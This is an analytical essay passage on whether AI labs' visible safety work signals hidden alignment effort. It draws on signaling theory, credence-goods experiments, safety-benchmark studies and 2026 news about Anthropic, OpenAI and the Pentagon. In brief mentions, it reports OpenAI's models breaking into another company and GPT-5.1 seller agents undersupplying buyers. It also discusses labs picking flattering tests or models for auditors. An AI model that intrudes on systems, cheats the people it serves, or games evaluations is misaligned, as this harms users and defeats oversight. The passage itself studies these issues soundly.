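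Visible work earns a reputation because outsiders take it as evidence about work they cannot see. Whether they should depends on who else could produce the same evidence. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines two kinds of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each worker has. In the example, education makes no one more productive, and a unit of it costs weaker workers 1 and stronger workers 0.5, in money and effort combined.

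Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while stronger workers spend 0.75 for the same gain. Only the stronger workers study, so the employer's belief about education is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. If both kinds of worker had to spend the same amount on education, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

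A credible signal can still be wasteful. If the two kinds of worker are equally common and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, the stronger workers earn 2 but keep only 1.25 after paying for their education. Careful labs could likewise end up worse off if they have to prove they are careful.

Under Spence's condition, a signal separates careful labs from careless ones only if careless labs find it more expensive or gain less from it. Research papers are a poor signal by this standard. A lab needs skilled researchers to write a good safety paper, so papers do show that it employs some, but a lab that neglects its internal monitoring can write them too. In the two-task model it can write them at lower cost, which is the reverse of what Spence requires. With k at 0.5, the first unit of visible work costs almost nothing to a lab doing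 no hidden work, but it costs 2 to a lab doing 4 units of hidden work, because that lab has to take people off something else.

Publishing a policy costs even less. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists ethics pledges with no policy, board or audits behind them among the ways companies overstate what they do with AI, and compares them to sustainability pledges from firms that change nothing. A promise to stop work at a certain level of danger restricts a careless lab more than a careful one only if outsiders can tell when the lab has reached that level. If they can't, both labs can publish the same promise.

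Giving outside evaluators access comes closer to meeting the condition. Any lab that does so uses staff time and risks some leaks, but a careless lab also risks exposure. Suppose access means a loss of 3 for any lab, a reputation for care is worth 10, and exposure would mean a loss of 20 for a careless lab. The careless lab will still invite evaluators unless they have more than a 35 per cent chance of finding the neglect. Access is therefore a weak signal if the lab chooses what the evaluators look at or can stop them from publishing.

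Forgone revenue is harder to judge, because a delayed launch may cost a careful lab and a careless one the same sales. The careful lab, however, gets more in return. Suppose a reputation for care is again worth 10 to either lab, and the careful lab also values the reduction in risk at 8. It would accept a delay costing up to 18, while a lab indifferent to the risk would accept one costing at most 10. A delay that costs 6 is no evidence of care, because either lab would accept it, but a delay that costs 15 is good evidence. Outsiders can draw this inference only if they know what the delay cost the lab.

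Spence limits his analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Labs publish often, so by the repeat-sale argument even statements that take them little effort to make are somewhat credible where someone can check them.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation with Askell and Hadfield, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a convincing demonstration of benignness should make outsiders highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and cause one. They should also be confident that the developer has no plans to harm anyone and that its statements about risks, safeguards and uses are complete and accurate. Brundage considers this standard far higher than any that companies' pre-launch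 testing had met when he wrote, before the 2024 American presidential election.

Brundage says the standard is hard to meet because AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can help or harm, and because the information that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though cars are a much narrower technology than AI. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a lab's claims without releasing the evidence behind them, and that regulators could require certain disclosures so that no company puts itself at a commercial disadvantage by sharing information alone.

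Brundage's most distinctive proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for people who report false claims, modelled on the bounties that the American securities regulator pays to whistleblowers. One abuse he has in mind is a lab deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors, which an employee could know about when the auditor does not. In Spence's terms, the bounty would raise the cost of a signal for exactly the labs that are faking it. Brundage admits that such a system could also tempt people to leak sensitive information or to create the misconduct they report.

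### The word "safetywashing"

Critics apply the word safetywashing to companies that take credit for cheap signals. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl took the word from greenwashing, and his example was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it, though he warned that the figures probably came from a book hostile to the company.

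Scholl thought that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would exaggerate how much their work contributed to it. He pointed to a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every kind of software and called this the safest path to general intelligence. But he thought greenwashing sometimes has value. Hotels save on laundry when they put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels, and in *Safetywashing* he guesses that the signs help the environment a little too.

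Six months later, a reader of a similar post on another forum objected that people would use the word to attack anyone whose approach to safety they disliked. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but nobody knows the correct way to make AI safe, so nobody can say objectively that a lab is doing it wrong. The reader also thought that training a model not to produce hateful answers might be a reasonable step towards preventing worse behaviour later, rather than a distraction.

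I think the objection is right about research strategy, since a lab that bets on one alignment method when its critics prefer another is not misleading anyone. The objection is weaker against factual claims. If a lab says it monitors all internal use of its models but monitors only half, the claim is false whichever theory of alignment turns out to be correct.

People also disagree about whether "safetywashing" implies bad intent. Some researchers take it as an accusation of deceit and reject it because they know colleagues at the labs who are sincere. Others reply that most distortion is unconscious, and that people with billions of dollars at stake can persuade themselves that whatever suits their employer is also good for safety. As used here, the word doesn't imply bad intent. The lab in the two-task model would be safetywashing if it pointed to its doubled effort as proof of greater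 safety, even if its leaders believed the claim.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, replied to Scholl that he and a colleague had designed a questionnaire for any paper claiming to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Critics expected researchers to fill it in as a formality and feared it would push people with nothing to say about safety to claim some connection to it. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack, whereas authors can adjust a vague claim to suit each audience.

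### What safety benchmarks measure

Two years later, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and others tried to test such claims with data in *Safetywashing* (2024). They asked whether a model could do better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models, simply by being more capable. Labs often publish these scores when they release a model. If greater capability alone could raise them, a lab could present ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety.

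The researchers combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

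| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
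| Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP cybersecurity | −86% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. It was hard to guess which ones from their descriptions. For example, of two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1 per cent correlation.

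A lab that compared two of its models by Brier score could report better calibration when only accuracy had improved. For example, a model that is 90 per cent sure of every answer and gets 90 per cent right has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is 60 per cent sure and gets 60 per cent right. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so by the formula Ren and colleagues use, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24.

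Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with researchers' desire for grants and a habit of treating anything from a famous safety team as safety work, but they do not measure these motives. They do show that the good intentions of a benchmark's designers do little to prevent safetywashing. One part of BBQ, a test for social bias, has a 77 per cent correlation with capability, and BBQ's designers included that part only for comparison with the questions that reveal bias. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited results on it as a measure of safety.

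A high correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useless. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off. But the lab would have made that improvement anyway, so it is weak evidence of the lab's effort on safety. Ren and colleagues add that overall risk can rise at the same time, because a more capable model also knows more that could help an attacker. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

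Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and later results differ somewhat. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1) between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. After an adjustment for capability, the organisation that built a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in rank on a misalignment measure and more than half on jailbreaks. With so few models these estimates are rough, but they suggest that some safety scores reflect choices a lab makes, and that a lab cannot improve them just by building a bigger model.

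A lab's safety results also depend on which test is used. In the same audit, half of the 22 models refused every request in a simpler version of the jailbreak test that used a single attack template, so their scores did not show which labs were more careful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that tests of the same capability usually rank models similarly, while safety tests with the same label often do not. For benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. A lab that can choose among several tests of "bias" may well find one on which its model looks good.

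Safety is hard to score partly because it depends on who uses a system and for what, so a score that leaves these out can't show whether the system is safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a model from 2019, because GPT-5 knows far more and GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. The same skill that makes a model a good chemistry tutor could also help a poisoner. A safety score is therefore most informative to a buyer comparing labs if capability doesn't drive it, someone other than the lab chose the test, and the test resembles the buyer's own use. Even then, it reveals little about hidden work such as internal monitoring.

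### The case for visible work

Visible work has a large advantage over hidden work because other labs can use it. A lab's internal monitoring protects only its own systems, while rivals can copy a published method for training models to refuse dangerous requests. In the two-task model, suppose each unit of visible work adds 0.3 to the lab's own safety and 0.1 to that of each of four competitors. Each unit then adds 0.7 in total, which is above k. When B rises from 2 to 8, the lab's own safety still falls from 4 to 2.4, but total safety across all five labs rises by 1.6.

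Whether that trade is good depends on the source of the danger. Adding up safety across labs makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It is a poor measure if one badly monitored lab could cause a catastrophe, because the other four labs would be only slightly safer, while the lab that wrote the papers would have stopped monitoring its own models.

Publication can also change what other labs consider normal. Ren and colleagues note that popular benchmarks direct research effort and funding, so a good one can steer competition for scores toward something that matters. They are less hopeful about rules for using benchmarks properly. Early tests of how well image-recognition models handle corrupted pictures used measures that adjusted for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

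Brundage makes a related argument, that a lab can be more cautious if it knows its rivals are being careful too. Visible work at one lab could then increase hidden work at others, but only if those rivals believe what they see, and they know better than most customers how little it costs to publish a policy or a paper.

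## Experiments and field studies in markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Economists have tested some of the economic models' assumptions about how sellers behave when nobody can check their work. They have run small laboratory markets in which participants trade for real money, and they have compared restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes before and after officials published information about their quality.

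### A laboratory market with 936 students

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports the first large experiment on credence goods, in which 936 undergraduates acted as buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major. A cheap service, which cost the seller 2 points, solved only minor problems, and an expensive one, which cost 6, solved either kind. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing.

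The seller posted a price for each service, and the buyer decided whether to trade without knowing which problem they had. The seller then learned what the buyer needed and chose which service to provide and which of the two prices to charge. Anyone who didn't trade in a round earned 1.6 points. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds, and four points were worth one euro.

A seller could cheat by undersupplying (giving the cheap service to someone who needed the expensive one), by oversupplying, or by charging for the expensive service after providing the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues switched four factors on and off, making sixteen conditions. Liability forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability forced them to charge for the service they had provided, so buyers could confirm what they got, though not whether it was enough. Reputation let buyers recognise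 sellers and remember their own dealings with them, but not learn how other buyers had fared. Competition let buyers see four sellers' prices and choose among them. Without competition, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

If everyone cared only about money, a market with none of these factors should have no trade. Sellers would always provide the cheap service and charge the higher price. Buyers would then have a 50 per cent chance of 10 points, worth 5 on average. Since they could keep 1.6 by staying out, they would pay no more than 3. A seller who received 3 would earn only 1 point after costs, less than the 1.6 that sellers could also keep by staying out.

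In theory, either liability or verifiability fixes this. Under verifiability, a seller can set the two prices four points apart, matching the gap in costs. The seller then earns the same from both services and has no reason to cheat, and buyers can see that from the prices.

In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trading that buyers and sellers achieved together. Undersupply is the share of buyers with a major problem who received the cheap service.

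| Condition | Trade | Efficiency | Undersupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| No safeguard, with reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| No safeguard, with competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| No safeguard, with both | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Verifiability, with reputation | 60% | 30% | 38% |
| Verifiability, with competition | 88% | 34% | 53% |
| Verifiability, with both | 93% | 46% | 36% |
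| Liability (range over eight conditions) | 76–99% | 71–96% | impossible |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted. In markets without reputation or competition, it raised efficiency from below 20 per cent to above 80 per cent. But the experiment's software made undersupply impossible, and no court can do that. Dulleck and colleagues point out that courts often cannot establish whether a service was good enough, and that the outcome may also depend on the customer's behaviour. The laboratory gain is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a law would achieve than to a forecast.

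Verifiability alone had almost no effect, because sellers posted prices that removed the temptation to supply the wrong service in only about 4 per cent of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which divide the gain equally if the seller is honest but leave a profit of 4 on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one. Some sellers behaved worse than the theory predicts even when both services were equally profitable. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 either way, while a buyer with a minor problem earns 6 from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. Sellers who posted margins like these oversupplied in 40 per cent of cases, and Dulleck and colleagues think some of them disliked earning less than the buyer.

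A lab that published an honest log of its computing power, as Dean and Larsen propose, would give outsiders something similar to verifiability. They could confirm how much went to safety, but not whether it was enough. In the experiment, verifiability helped most when buyers could also recognise sellers and choose between them. Undersupply was then 36 per cent, compared with 60 per cent with verifiability alone.

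### Reputation raised trust more than quality

With no safeguard and no competition, reputation increased trade from 45 to 63 per cent and sellers' profits from 2.69 to 3.21 points a round. Undersupply was about the same, at 56 per cent with reputation and 53 without. Buyers earned 0.75 points a round with reputation and 1.00 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and in both cases they would have done better by never trading. Overcharging fell from 88 to 62 per cent, the only improvement in sellers' conduct.

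Buyers trusted sellers they could recognise, although those sellers were no more likely to solve a major problem. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have harmed buyers by making them too credulous. An AI lab's reputation could have the same effect if customers and officials scrutinise the lab less because it has a reputation to lose, while the work they cannot see does not improve.

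Buyers punished bad service when they noticed it. In the two conditions without liability, reputation or competition, 57 per cent of buyers traded again in the round after a satisfactory service, but only 32 per cent did so after an undersupply. However, the cheap service was enough to satisfy a buyer with a minor problem, so a seller who always provided it disappointed only about half of the customers.

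Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had run similar experiments in which every buyer needed high quality and so always discovered cheating. Reputation improved those markets considerably. Dulleck and colleagues suggest the difference in detection as one explanation for the different results, which agrees with the repeat-sale argument.

The experiment gave sellers little reason to protect their reputations. With random pairing, a buyer met the same seller only about four times in 16 rounds, and buyers couldn't warn each other. Everyone also knew when the game would end, so in theory reputation should have had no effect. A lab that expects to sell for decades to customers who read the news has more to lose from a bad reputation than these sellers did. The result is weak evidence about how much quality a reputation can sustain over many years, but stronger evidence that trust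 can rise without quality rising too.

### Sellers who did the work anyway

In the market with no safeguard, reputation or competition, 13 of the 48 sellers gave every buyer the right service in all 16 rounds. That count comes from the working paper version of *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009). The published article gives 13 as the number of sellers who always undersupplied, but it puts their share at 29 per cent, which would be 14 sellers, and the share of always-honest sellers at 27 per cent, which would be 13. The two versions match on trade, efficiency and undersupply, but some of their overcharging rates differ.

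These sellers gave up money when nobody could have forced them to, which supports the idea that a lab's leaders might fund safety work out of conviction. But they gave up little. Providing the expensive service instead of the cheap one cost a seller four points, or one euro. Because trade took place in 45 per cent of rounds and half of the cases involved major problems, the average seller faced that choice only three or four times. A lab's leaders may have to give up months of progress and, unlike the students, they answer to investors.

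Buyers couldn't identify the honest minority of sellers, so on average they still earned less than they would have by staying out of the market. Dishonest sellers profited from whatever trust the honest ones had built. If outsiders can't tell careful labs from careless ones, a careful lab may likewise make its rivals look more trustworthy than they are.

Evidence from real trades suggests that training and professional standing do not remove the temptation to exploit buyers. Dulleck and colleagues cite studies in which Caesarean rates responded to doctors' fees, and Japanese doctors who sold medicines prescribed more of those with higher profit margins. In a Swiss study they mention, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Medicine mostly suffers from too much treatment, whereas students in the experiment mostly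 provided too little. Dulleck and colleagues attribute the difference partly to insurance, because patients who don't pay the bill worry less about unnecessary care, and partly to doctors' fear of lawsuits when a diagnosis is uncertain.

Buyers in the experiment could tell from their earnings after each round whether the service had been good enough, whereas AI labs' customers often never learn whether a model's alignment is good enough. The student sellers also knew exactly what each buyer needed, which AI labs do not. Finally, a bad service in the experiment hurt only the person who had chosen to buy it, while a poorly aligned model can hurt other people too. These differences suggest that reputation would do less for alignment than it did for the buyers in the experiment, where its effect was already small.

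### The same market with language models

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model playing every buyer and seller. Each condition had 15 markets, each with four sellers competing for four buyers over 16 rounds. Besides adding or removing reputation and verifiability, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt. They gave some agents no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between buyer and seller, or to maximise the two sides' joint payoff.

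The table compares undersupply by these agents with undersupply by the students of 2011, in markets with competition and no safeguard.

| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% |
| Agents with no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| Agents told to maximise their own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told to care about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| Agents told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

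The goal in the prompt mattered far more than reputation. Agents playing buyers mostly responded to low prices and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. Sellers with the joint-payoff goal charged so little that they lost about a point per round, which illustrates the earlier warning that leaders who value safety for its own sake still need money to pay for it.

Erlei and Meub also report that the effect of reputation on buyers' income depended on the agents' prompt. Reputation lowered buyers' total income over 16 rounds from $160 to $55 when agents were prompted to maximise their own payoff, but raised it from $103 to $184 when agents had no stated goal.

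I doubt that reputation caused most of the first change. If every seller provides the cheap service and half of the buyers have a major problem, the eight players can together earn at most $12 a round on average. The payoff-maximising markets without reputation earned about $15, even though sellers undersupplied every buyer with a major problem. The reported prices and incomes imply that about 69 per cent of the buyers who traded there happened to have a minor problem, compared with about 48 per cent in the markets with reputation. If the share had been half in both, buyers would have earned about 1.2 points a round without reputation and 1.1 with it. This difference doesn't affect the undersupply rates in the table, because they count only buyers with a major problem.

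The simulation is useful evidence about markets in which AI agents trade for people, but much weaker evidence about the people who run AI companies. The agents' motives came from a sentence in a prompt, while a founder's motives are mixed and can change under pressure. All the agents used the same model, so the 15 markets in each condition are closer to repeated runs of one player than to a sample of different people. GPT-5.1's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment. The agents behaved more uniformly than any group of students, with undersupply usually close to zero or 100 per cent.

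### Restaurant hygiene grades

Researchers could see every seller's choices in the experiments, and outside the laboratory officials can sometimes reveal hidden quality by publishing inspection results. In January 1998, after a television report had shown dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades for hygiene that restaurants would display to customers. Diners can judge the food but can't see the state of the refrigerator, and someone who falls ill often can't tell which meal was responsible.

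Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades, which cities within the county adopted at different times. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C, so customers were responding to the grades. Inspectors might have become more generous, since an unusual number of scores were exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also needed evidence that didn't depend on the scores. They compared hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and estimated that the grades had cut them by 20 per cent.

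Later work undermined the estimate for illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness therefore fell afterwards both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Once they allowed for this, they found no good evidence that the grades had prevented illness.

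Their criticism does not undermine the findings on scores and revenue, which are the parts that correspond to a lab's reputation. Customers rewarded good grades and restaurants earned better ones, but the benefit to health remains unproven. Daniel Ho had found similar weaknesses in other cities in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and in New York a good score did little to predict how clean the same restaurant would be at its next inspection. A published grade for an AI lab would need to be checked for whether it separates good labs from bad ones and whether it predicts anything about their later conduct.

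### Hospital report cards

From the end of 1990, New York State published death rates for heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and later for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals treating sicker patients would not look worse than they were. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992.

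A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Adjusting for how sick patients are fully corrects for such refusals only if the state can measure everything a surgeon can see. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) therefore covers all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, and compares New York and Pennsylvania with other states between 1987 and 1994. A hospital couldn't improve this measure by turning patients away, because those patients remained in the data.

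Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons operated on healthier patients after the performance reports began, judging by how much hospital care the patients had needed in the previous year. Very ill patients also became more likely to reach hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit. On balance, however, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports did harm, at least in the short run, because they led to higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) supports part of their explanation. It found that 63 per cent of heart surgeons surveyed in Pennsylvania were less willing to operate on severely ill patients because of the reports.

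Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found more benefit from the reports. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, they estimated that a New York hospital the state had identified as having a high death rate lost about 10 per cent of its bypass patients over the following year, and found that such hospitals then improved. Their findings and those of Dranove and colleagues can both be true, because their study covers patients who had surgery, while Dranove and colleagues also count those who might have needed it and didn't get it.

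Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied why surgeons in Pennsylvania improved. Learning how their results compared with those of colleagues had about four times as large an effect as losing patients to other surgeons. Like the 13 honest students, these surgeons cared about the work itself, but they needed better information before that concern could change what they did. A lab whose leaders sincerely want to be careful could gain in the same way from outside evaluators who tell it where its safeguards are weak, even if no customer reads the findings.

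An AI lab can do the equivalent of refusing difficult patients by choosing flattering tests, or by not releasing a system that would score badly and using it only internally, where outsiders don't test it. The New York figures improved partly because of real changes in surgery, but the published rate alone couldn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

### Nursing homes and the measures nobody published

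The nursing-home studies bear most directly on the question of visible and hidden work, because researchers could see quality that the public could not. In November 2002 the American government began publishing clinical measures for nursing homes nationwide, including how many residents had bedsores or were physically restrained. The homes recorded the underlying data themselves, along with other aspects of residents' health that the government collected but did not publish.

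Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that published quality measures improved after publication began, while unpublished ones got worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this result when work on the two sets of measures competes for the same staff.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, found more hopeful results for the same programme. The unpublished measures improved overall, with the largest gains in homes that scored well or improved a lot on the published measures. In low-scoring homes, the unpublished measures stayed the same or worsened. The studies probably disagree at least partly because they followed different unpublished measures and allowed differently for trends that had begun before 2002.

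Both patterns fit the two-task model, because k, the degree to which visible and hidden work compete, can differ between organisations. A well-run home might meet the new demand by training its staff or improving its routines, which would also help residents in ways the government didn't publish. A home short of staff and money might have to move people from one task to another. If labs are similar, publishing safety scores would improve hidden work at the labs that already do it well, but would help least, or even do harm, at the labs that most need to improve.

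## How customers and investors have reacted to safety news

AI labs do not receive official safety grades, as Los Angeles restaurants do for hygiene, so customers and investors learn about safety mainly from the news. In February 2026 they saw Anthropic refuse the American government's terms for using its models, and in July they learned that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Their responses give some idea of how much money a lab can gain or lose through its reputation for safety.

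### A refused contract

In early 2026 Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the American defence department. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

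Users reacted within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous month. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on Friday and another 51 per cent on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's American store.

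Uninstalls rose 295 per cent, to about four times the previous day's number, but Lee does not give the number, so it is unclear how many customers OpenAI lost. Other figures suggest that it lost only a small share. That weekend, ChatGPT had only about 2 per cent fewer daily American app users than in the previous week, although visits to its website were down 17 per cent. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if one ChatGPT user in 60 had switched, Claude's audience would have doubled while ChatGPT lost less than 2 per cent of its own.

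Other data firms agree that Claude surged but differ on how far. Appfigures estimated that Claude's American downloads grew by 88 per cent on Saturday and passed ChatGPT's that day, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Sensor Tower reported that Claude passed ChatGPT on Monday. Similarweb's figures, reproduced in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, show ChatGPT still far ahead on Sunday, with 312,210 downloads to Claude's 185,510. They also show ChatGPT's downloads rising slightly that day, while Sensor Tower's show them falling.

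ChatGPT regained first place in Apple's App Store within about two weeks, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal controversy* (2026) called the backlash short-lived. But Claude kept growing. Its share of daily American users of chatbot apps rose from 1.5 per cent in January to 13.1 per cent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 per cent, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

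ChatGPT had been losing share long before the dispute. Apptopia put its share at 69.1 per cent in January 2025, so it lost about 2 percentage points a month over that year and 2.4 points a month between January and April 2026. The main change was that Claude grew in early 2026, while Google's Gemini, which had taken much of the lost share in 2025, stayed at about 25 per cent.

The Pentagon dispute cannot explain all of Claude's growth. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI for putting advertisements in ChatGPT. It had entered the top ten by 13 February, two weeks before the contract collapsed. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting people import their chatbot's memory of them from a rival service. Similarweb warned that political concerns might not be the only cause of the surge. ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads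 Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* cites Similarweb estimates that Claude's daily users rose from about 5 million in early February to 11.3 million on 2 March, a period that includes both the advertisements and the dispute.

### What the users were rewarding

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about what a customer may do with a model, whereas alignment spending goes towards making the model behave as its developer intends. A well-aligned model could be very effective for mass surveillance, and a lab could forbid surveillance in its contracts while spending almost nothing on alignment. Amodei's one argument about the technology itself was that current models are too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, but this gave the people who switched to Claude that weekend no new information about how much Anthropic spent on making its models reliable.

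In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. That change bears much more directly on alignment spending, since delay is one of the main things a lab gives up for alignment. If users had been rewarding safety effort in general, the news should have counted against Anthropic, whose downloads were rising sharply at the time. Digiday's explanation is that the public was responding to "the fight it can see" and had not read the fine print.

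Users also punished OpenAI, even though the two companies claimed similar limits. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, the protections Anthropic had asked for. Pulsar, a firm that tracks online conversation, scored out of 100 how positively people discussed each company. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before the agreement to 63.9 after it, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3, so the gap widened mostly because of anger at OpenAI.

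Some of that anger was political. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and that people calling for a boycott pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Some users would presumably have deleted ChatGPT over any deal with that administration, whatever safeguards the contract included.

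Anthropic's refusal was still a more expensive signal than a policy or a paper. The contract itself was small, worth at most about 1.2 per cent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. But Hegseth had warned the company about the supply-chain label before it refused, so its leaders knew they were also risking business with the government's other suppliers. By Spence's reasoning, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will turn down a powerful customer on principle, but poor evidence about alignment, because refusing would have cost no more for a lab that neglected its internal monitoring.

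The public reaction changed OpenAI's behaviour. On Monday 2 March, Altman admitted in a post that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). He also said that OpenAI would amend the contract to state that its systems would not be used to spy on American citizens (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). Angry users won this promise in three days. They could do so because the dispute concerned a published agreement on a subject that anyone can understand. Users who worry about how a monitoring team is staffed have no comparable text to object to.

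Anthropic lost some of its standing with the government by refusing. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, it warned that it might lose material revenue because of the order to federal agencies and the supply-chain label. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that Anthropic said such government action could also harm its reputation, including with customers. App users had admired the company for the same decision. A stance that pleases one audience can therefore lose a lab money with another.

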